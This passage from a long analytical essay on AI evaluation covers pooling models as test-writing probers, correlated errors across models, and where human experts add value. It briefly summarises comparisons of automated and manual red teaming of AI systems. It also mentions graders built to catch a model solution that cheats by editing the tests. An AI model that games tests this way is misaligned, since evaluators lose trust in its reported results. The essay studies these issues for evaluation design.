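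Claude also proposed different tasks, on topics such as quantum-inspired biology, musical composition and synaesthesia (a blending of the senses). In one, GPT-4o had to invent a language for the Resonants, a species that lives in dark water and navigates by echoes, and the run recorded its answer as a success. In another, GPT-4o had to build a cipher from a list of colour words, but it used animal names instead.

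These results suggest, but don't prove, that Claude has wider reach. No procedure can settle whether an invented language is good, whereas anyone can confirm that "dog" is not a colour. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks like inventing a language are extremely hard to score automatically. Their crowd workers checked only tasks that GPT-4o had written, so nobody knows how many of Claude's 2,873 tasks were valid. The extra clusters may also exaggerate the variety of tasks, since an alien language and a piece of music have different descriptions even if both mainly test fluent writing about something imaginary.

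Lu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use several probers, but their result supports replacing GPT-4o with Claude at least as well. Claude's tasks covered most of the areas that GPT-4o's did, so a pool of the two might find little more than Claude alone. The researchers didn't run such a pool or count the areas that only GPT-4o reached.

### Sharing a fixed number of answers

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma) on questions with many good answers, such as requests for a joke or an easy way to remember a formula. To keep the budget fixed, each method had to produce 50 answers per question.

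Their measure, diversity coverage, rewards answers that are both different and good. One model removes any answer that means the same as an earlier answer, and another model scores the rest from 1 to 10. Coverage is the sum of those scores divided by the highest possible sum, which is 500 for 50 answers. If 40 of the 50 answers are distinct and each scores 3, coverage is 120/500, or 24%.

| Method | 1,000 questions from real users | 92 curated questions |
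|---|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| The best single model | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| The best two models, with 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| The best model for each question, chosen with hindsight | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Sharing the budget between the two best models helped slightly on users' questions and hurt slightly on the other set. The gain came from two OLMo models, so it isn't evidence for mixing families. The pair that did worse than a single model combined Qwen with Llama. The gain also disappeared when Liu and colleagues chose the models on one part of the users' questions and tested them on another, where the best pair and the best single model both scored 23.8%.

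The 33.0% for a perfect choice is a generous upper limit. Reaching it requires generating 50 answers from each of the 18 models, scoring all 900 and keeping the 50 from whichever model did best. Some of the gain would appear even if the 18 models were identical, because the best of 18 runs is usually better than an average one. The researchers didn't compare the 33.0% with the best of 18 runs of one model.

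They also trained a router, a small program that reads a question and predicts which model will cover it best. On held-out users' questions, the router scored 26.3% with one model per question and 26.7% with two. On the curated questions, which were unlike those in its training, its single choice did not significantly beat the best single model. With two models per question, however, it reached 42.2%, compared with 38.3% for a fixed pair. The fixed pair did worse here than in the table because the researchers had chosen it using users' questions. Matching models to questions therefore helped more than just using two models. A pool of probers could do something similar by giving each member the subject areas where it added the most during the trial.

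The scores don't carry over to probing. The smallest OLMo, with one billion parameters, was the best single model on users' questions. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but they averaged only about 3 out of 10 for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 distinct answers of higher quality and scored 20.8%. A prober that wrote dozens of different but poor tests would be much less useful, since invalid tests provide no information about the subject.

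A pool may still be useful when evaluators don't know which model is best. In a small experiment on ten questions, Liu and colleagues divided the 50 answers among randomly chosen models. Coverage rose from 20.9% with one model to 24.3% with ten. When they added models in order of individual score, larger pools were no better than the top model. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ten combinations of model and temperature. With an equal budget, the mixture covered more than the average combination on every task. It beat the best combination on one task, by 0.010, and fell short of it on two others, by 0.061 and 0.009.

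### How alike different models' ideas are

Pooling would add little if all models had the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that they nearly do. They put 100 open-ended questions from real users to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of the models in detail, with 50 answers per question from each. They compared embeddings of the answers on a similarity scale where unrelated texts score about 0.1 and identical ones score 1.

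Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. For each question, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers. These came from about eight models on average, but would all have come from one if every model had its own style and ideas. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The researchers warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

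Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some of the same data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and dispute these measures. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity scores with those for answers to different questions, which share neither topic nor format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs of these answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 mark that the original paper treated as a sign of convergence. The original paper's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

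The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models' answers were impossible to tell apart, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between the extremes, and nobody has measured the count for a set of truly different writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not find support for the two clusters either. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and had a model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and many other comparisons appeared much less often. In 2,150 of the original answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. So the models did tend to make the same comparison, at least on this topic, which was among the least varied of the 12 that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have also compared time to a river for thousands of years, and neither study measured how often human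 writers would do so today.

When evaluators pool models, the rarer ideas matter more than the most common one. If the rare ideas differ between models, a pool will find some that one model would almost never produce. Otherwise, evaluators can find the same ideas by running one model for longer. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the rare ideas differ, but they report that many of the rare metaphors came from five models that listed several options in one answer.

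Probing also differs from this experiment because a prober with an archive has to avoid repeating itself. It soon uses up its most obvious ideas and has to propose something else. Similar first answers are therefore weak evidence about whether two probers would still overlap after 1,000 tests.

Simple changes to the prompt can also vary a single model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to avoid what most language models would say. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. When evaluators compare a pool with its best member, they should also vary that member's instructions, since this takes almost no extra work.

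### Errors that different models share

Pool members may also mark one another's answers, but this works poorly if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on HuggingFace's. When two models on Helm both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%.

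More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, models agreed on errors about 5.5 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, but only 2.2 points more if they had the same developer. On HuggingFace, having the same developer added 6.6 points and having the same basic design added 7.6, more than accuracy did. Choosing probers from different families may therefore help, but if the pool is made up of each company's strongest model, their errors will be less varied than the mix of companies suggests.

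Some of this agreement may have causes other than a shared weakness. Accurate models fail mostly on the hardest questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models can agree on the right answer and appear to make the same mistake.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence against faulty answer keys as the main cause of shared errors. In the study, 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors on the same items had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7. Only 5.5% of the key's answers looked doubtful, and removing those items changed the models' average errors only slightly. Pairs of models from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than other pairs.

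Shared errors limit how accurate a vote can be. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for a standard statistical model in which every pair of models has equally correlated errors, that some error remains however many models are added, even when their answers are combined in the best possible way. Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 by majority vote, compared with 15.4 for similar groups that answered equally many questions.

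A valid finding counts even if only one prober in the pool makes it, but the evaluators have to recognise that it is valid. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote on only 84.3%. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the 98.4%, since the questions were multiple-choice. Even so, voting often failed to pick out a right answer that at least one model had given. A pool therefore needs a hard verifier or another trusted answer key to benefit from correct answers that only some of its members find.

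### Different strengths on professional tasks

Models can share many errors and still succeed on different tasks. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models from 10 organisations on 223 workplace problems that are easy to misread. In one, a buyer offers to acquire a company but demands an answer within 48 hours. A model that only calculates whether the price is fair misses that the deadline suggests the buyer thinks the company is worth more. A response passes only if it meets all five of the task's mandatory criteria.

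Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47. They had 26 in common, so together they passed 82, which is 21 more than Claude Opus 4.6 passed alone. If their successes had been independent, they would have had only about 13 in common and passed 95 together.

The top eight models together covered 113 tasks, or 50.7% of the benchmark, and 44 of these were passed by only one model. If the models' successes had been independent, they would have covered about 176 tasks with the same individual pass rates. Maloo also built the pool one model at a time, always adding the model that covered the most new tasks. Opus contributed 61 tasks, GPT-5.4 added 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro added 13. GLM-5 Turbo had passed ten more tasks than Gemini, but fewer of them were new to the pool.

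Some of this variety may be chance. If a single model passed each of 104 tasks half the time and never passed the others, two runs of it would pass about 52 tasks each. They would have about 26 in common and together cover about 78, much like Opus and GPT-5.4. Maloo ran each model three times but used only its best run, and did not report how many tasks each model's three runs covered together. The scoring adds more noise, because one model judged every criterion and a single wrong verdict can turn a pass into a failure.

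The differences by subject are harder to explain by chance. Opus passed 50% of the tasks about advisers with conflicts of interest, while GPT-5.4 passed almost none. GPT-5.4 passed 67% of the consulting tasks and 55% of the strategy tasks, while Opus passed almost none of either. Some of these categories are small, but chance would rarely produce such a clear split.

These figures are for solving problems, but Maloo also used a pool for a task closer to probing. Gemini, Claude and GPT models each drafted marking criteria for every task, and Maloo combined the best ones. No single model reliably noticed every trap. For example, one might spot a conflict of interest but miss a requirement to use the data provided, while another might spot a badly designed incentive but miss how a decision would look to others. Maloo doesn't give numbers for this, so the evidence is only suggestive.

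### How much another prober adds

Overlap can greatly reduce the value of a second prober. Suppose two probers each find 40% of all the kinds there are, and so each miss 60%. If their misses are independent, both miss a given kind with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and together they find 64%. If the misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a kind is

0.6² + ρ × 0.6 × 0.4.

With ρ = 0.6, the probability that both probers miss is 0.36 + 0.144 = 0.504, so the pair finds 49.6%. The second prober adds 9.6 percentage points instead of 24. It finds 40% of all kinds but only 16% of those the first one missed.

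For larger pools, the total also depends on why the misses correlate. The table assumes that some kinds are easier to find than others, with the chance of finding each one following a beta distribution. Every prober finds 40% of kinds on its own.

| Correlation between misses | Two probers | Five probers | Ten probers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.32 | 56% | 75% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 60% | 67% |
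| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

With a correlation of 0.6, ten probers find only slightly more than two independent ones would. Nobody has measured the correlation for real probers. The results for Opus and GPT-5.4 on KWBench imply a correlation of about 0.32 between their failures. The correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 among the small models is a looser guide because it concerns the size of their errors, not which items they missed. Evaluators could measure the correlation between probers directly by giving several of them a subject with planted behaviours and recording which behaviours each one finds.

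A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows that results from a large pool of models can be far from independent. Twenty employers each used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. When the employers' models were chosen at random, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the models' agreement on them may have been correct.

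Every prober in the table also has its own full budget. If the members have to share one, each will find less. Suppose each of two probers finds 33% of kinds with half the budget. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, they find about 42% between them, barely more than the 40% that one of them would find with the whole budget. With independent misses, they would find 55%.

Pooling probers combines their mistakes as well as their discoveries. Suppose there are 100 kinds to find, and each prober reports 40 valid ones and 5 invalid ones. One prober's list is then 11% invalid. If five probers have a correlation of 0.6 but make entirely different mistakes, their merged list has about 60 valid kinds and 25 invalid ones, which makes it 29% invalid. The checker therefore has to be stricter for a pool than for one prober.

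### What no pool can find

When probers work separately, a pool can find only what at least one member would find alone. Members can find more by dividing up the work. One prober may propose a good legal puzzle but mark the answers badly, while another can mark them well but would never have thought of the puzzle. Together they can find something neither would have found alone. Someone still has to propose the test, and someone or some program has to decide which answer is right.

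In KWBench, all 16 models failed the same 107 of the 223 tasks. The top eight models together passed 113 tasks, and the other eight added only three. In 19 of the unsolved tasks, Maloo traces the failure to a shared habit of treating people in the scenario as cooperative when they had reasons to mislead. In one case, a company paid its developers for finding bugs, and the number of reported bugs rose by 316%. Every model praised the scheme, and none noticed that developers had found 67% of the bugs in their own code, which suggests that they were creating bugs to get paid for finding them.

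The models could explain the relevant concepts when asked directly, so they had the knowledge. Maloo suggests that training models to be helpful and agreeable may cause the habit, but did not test this. Probers that share the habit may never test whether the subject can spot such a scheme, and may mark a subject down for being suspicious. Adding a model from another company won't help if that company trained it similarly.

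When a pool's coverage stops growing, evaluators need to know whether its members are too similar or whether none of them can cover the remaining kinds. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a test for this, using nine models and 2,005 questions about cancer treatment. The test adds models one at a time, as in the procedure above, and measures how often each pair gets the same verdict. If coverage stalls and the models mostly agree, they may be redundant, and a more unusual member could help. If they often disagree, they probably share a blind spot.

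The test can mislead when most questions are too hard for all the models. Failing the same question counts as agreement, so a large shared blind spot makes the models look redundant. Evaluators can reduce this problem by measuring agreement only on questions that at least one model answered correctly.

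## Bringing in human experts

When all the models in a pool share a blind spot, a person may have to supply the missing idea. A physicist may have unpublished calculations in a notebook, and an engineer who has maintained a database for years knows which changes tend to break it. But at an assumed $150 an hour, a 40-hour week of an expert's time costs $6,000, enough for 13 runs like the one in which GPT-4o probed itself for 5,000 cycles. Evaluators therefore have to choose which of the prober's jobs to give to people.

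### Where people can help

Experts can supply a prober's starting material. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Some contributors took a finished calculation from their notes. More often, they reused their own work by changing the parameters of a problem from a recent paper. One contributor needed about a day to adapt a gravitational calculation from five dimensions to four. The researchers estimate that other experts, working without today's AI agents, would have needed several days because they would first have had to reconstruct the original calculation.

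An expert's problem can serve as a single test or as a seed for many. When an answer was a formula, Chandra and colleagues added specific numbers to the question so they could mark a numerical result. Anyone with the solution code could change those numbers to make more tests of the same kind. A seed from a field the prober had ignored could also widen the range of subjects tested.

Experts can also repair machine-written tasks, as graduate students did for 130 of the 210 questions in MATH². The alternative is to discard a flawed task and let the prober try again. In the GPT-4o run, each cycle cost about nine cents, so an hour of editing costs about as much as 1,700 more attempts. Repair makes sense for a task with an unusual idea that the prober is unlikely to produce again, but rarely for a routine algebra problem.

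Checking answers is most valuable where a mistake would create a false finding. In the earlier example of a soft verifier on very hard tasks, the archive held 69 apparent successes, of which 20 were real. An expert who spent an hour checking each one would need about 3.5 hours per real finding. At eight hours per check, that would rise to nearly 28 hours.

People can also notice which results matter. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and saw that, on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

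| Job for people | Choice | Cost in expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying seeds | Use each problem once, or have a program vary it | About 8 per problem, or 400 for 50 problems |
| Repairing tasks | Repair a flawed task, or discard it | 1 hour costs as much as 1,700 prober cycles |
| Checking answer keys | Check all 1,000 keys in the earlier example, or only the 145 behind apparent failures | 1,000 or 145 |
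| Judging findings | Read all 1,330 tests from the GPT-4o run, or one from each of its 25 groups | 111 or 2 |

Only the first row uses a time from a published case. The others assume the same rate of $150 an hour, with an hour to check a key and five minutes to read a finding. Reading one test per group is cheap but will usually miss the unusual result that makes expert reading worthwhile.

### Comparing people, programs and both together

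The closest comparisons come from red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system break its rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same challenges. Automated attempts had a higher success rate on most challenges, especially where systematic exploration or pattern matching helped. People sometimes did better when a challenge needed creative reasoning.

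*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) gives a rough comparison. Its automated tester succeeded 75% of the time with methods people devised, 78% with methods it proposed itself, and 82% with both (the paper also reports 86%). The human contribution was a library of existing methods, so the result doesn't show what an expert would add by working alongside the tester.

Neither comparison counts distinct kinds of finding or gives experts and programs equal budgets. A success rate is also a poor measure of the range of weaknesses found, because a program can score highly by exploiting one known weakness repeatedly. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no standard definition of success.

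*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says manual testing is still critical for finding new types of weakness, and cites Anthropic's view that manual testing can come before automated, quantitative tests. This suggests having people find the first example and programs produce variations, but the evidence for dividing the work this way comes mostly from experience.

An equal-budget test would need three arms. With $6,000 each, the first could buy 40 expert hours, the second 13 prober runs, and the third 20 expert hours and six runs. An independent checker would count the valid kinds in each arm. The combined arm would have to beat both others to show that combining people and programs works better than using either alone.

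### Tasks from engineers who know the code

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, built a benchmark of 100 software tasks written by practising engineers. Each task is a ticket, a short request for a change to a real codebase that its writer knows well. The subject has to navigate the code and make the change without breaking anything else.

1. The engineer submits a draft that names an exact version of the code, states the request and explains how to grade the result. A reviewer has to approve it before the engineer builds anything.
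2. The engineer writes a working solution and a grader. AI tools may help set up the computing environment, but they may not supply the idea or the solution.
3. The system grades the engineer's solution, the untouched code, and a change that only adds a comment. The solution must score 100% and the other two must score 0%.
4. The engineer has Claude Opus 5 attempt the task five times. If it scores zero every time, the engineer checks whether the grader is broken.
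5. A senior engineer reviews the task and the model's attempts, and returns the task if it falls short.

The median ticket has 148 words, while the median solution changes 471 lines. The difficulty must come from reasoning, such as working out how distant parts of the code interact, and not from information the subject can't find. Most grading criteria test what the software does, so a solution unlike the engineer's can still earn full marks. Nearly half of the tasks also include sample solutions that the grader must classify correctly, such as a valid alternative or a cheat that edits the tests. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the final tasks came from only 17. The recorded reasons for rejecting submissions include untested solutions and one impossible task.

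Seven models attempted each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 came next with 46.5%, and the lowest score was 32.2%.

On 80 tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit on all five attempts, partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues had selected the tasks for difficulty. No task was fully solved by all seven models either, but that is less informative because the three lowest-scoring models fully solved none.

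The two leaders often did well on different tasks. Their task scores had a correlation of only 0.42 and differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, eight in favour of Opus and six in favour of Astra. Random variation explains little of this, since each task score averages five attempts and correcting for the remaining noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.44. Choosing hard tasks may have lowered the correlation, and the models' different tool interfaces could also have affected the results. Even so, the experts' tasks revealed large differences between the two models that their average scores hide.

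### Whether an automated prober could have written them

The rules barred AI from supplying ideas and solutions, so ExpertCrowd-SWE doesn't test whether a model could have written the tasks. A model could easily write a 148-word ticket, but proving that the task is possible is much harder. The four lowest-scoring subjects earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts, so a prober of similar ability would seldom solve such a ticket itself.

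The prober could get around this by deleting a feature from working code, asking the subject to rebuild it, and using the original as proof that the task is possible. But if the original code is public, the subject may remember it. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit that found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from public software fixes. The audit also found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined.

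An experienced engineer's sense of what a good change must not do is harder to automate. Some tasks give a score of zero if the subject breaks certain rules, because the software's maintainers would reject the change however well the rest worked. On a task about cancelling queued jobs, Opus 5.5 scored zero on every attempt, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose overall score was less than half of Opus's, averaged 75.6%. A prober that relied on the project's existing tests could have missed this failure.

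METR has tested models on the related job of designing evaluations its researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. They still rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can apparently meet the bar without being useful. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) notes that METR has few tasks of this kind, which makes further progress hard to predict.

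A strong model could probably write some tasks like those in ExpertCrowd-SWE, but a weak one would need help with the solution and the rules. Evaluators could test this by sending drafts from models and engineers through the same review without telling the reviewers who wrote them. They could compare how many drafts pass and what kinds of failure the finished tasks expose.

### Where the experts' own knowledge runs out

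Human experts also have limits, and in some fields the strongest models being probed have reached them. A typical problem in TheoPhysEval would take a world expert working without AI up to about a day. With web search and programming tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case. With 50 problems, each wrong solution had lowered its score by two percentage points. Astra's disagreement with the solutions prompted these checks, so an error that it shared with an expert could have gone unnoticed. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their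 problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

Older expert-written tests contain many more errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reviewed 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of specialised academic knowledge. Of the 98 questions on which the original marking had rejected the model's answer, 86 had errors in the question or key, four had grading errors, and the model was wrong on only eight. After the researchers removed the 86 flawed questions, the average accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This correction could only favour the model, because the researchers checked only the questions it had apparently failed. They also found errors in 30 of 50 questions from a second expert-written physics benchmark.

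Human performance is also becoming a less useful yardstick. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people it hires for this as skilled professionals in fields such as software engineering and machine learning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure. By November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal.

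If a model outperforms the people METR hires, their scores no longer indicate how much more it could do, though finishing a week-long task doesn't show that it outperforms them. Measuring people also gets harder as tasks get longer. Faisal reports that most of the human times for METR's newer tasks are estimates. METR had already run out of difficult tasks in June, when 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

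### What experts add when the subject is better

Experts can still set a problem they could not solve themselves by starting from the answer. The only TheoPhysEval problem that Astra failed with web access was written this way. The contributor started with a differential equation, and the problem gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. None of the five models tested solved it, but the solution depends on reading the wording of the question loosely, so the failure may not be purely mathematical. Chandra and colleagues expect that experts could write more problems of this kind.

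When a subject disagrees with an answer key, an expert can often tell which is right, even if they couldn't have reached the answer alone. The physicists missed their own mistakes while solving the problems but found them once they had a reason to look again. The subject's answer narrows the expert's job to finding where the two solutions diverge.

Experts also know which questions nobody has answered. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, with no answer key. Astra solved the most according to every evaluator, but the evaluators may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they are wrong. The paper recommends supporting apparent discoveries with formal proofs, repeated calculations and a new literature search. Even with a formal proof, a specialist may have to confirm that it proves the intended claim and that nobody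 has published the result before.

The choice of problem may matter more as calculation becomes easier. Chandra and colleagues observe that agents asked for new physics problems dwell on details that people would find uninteresting, and that they are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. The researchers could not quantify either observation. A prober with the same habits could produce many tests that are correct but not useful.

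The evidence on judgement is thinner and harder to interpret. In METR's tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). A good score on tests like these may partly mean that a model shares the raters' opinions. The case for using experts is stronger when they supply tasks from their own work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned them than on the tasks in METR's original set, which were easier to do and to check.

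Evaluators can also turn experts' discoveries into tests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as effective as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early results cover only one technique, but evaluators could repeat the test with any new method that its inventors have measured and the model being tested has not seen.
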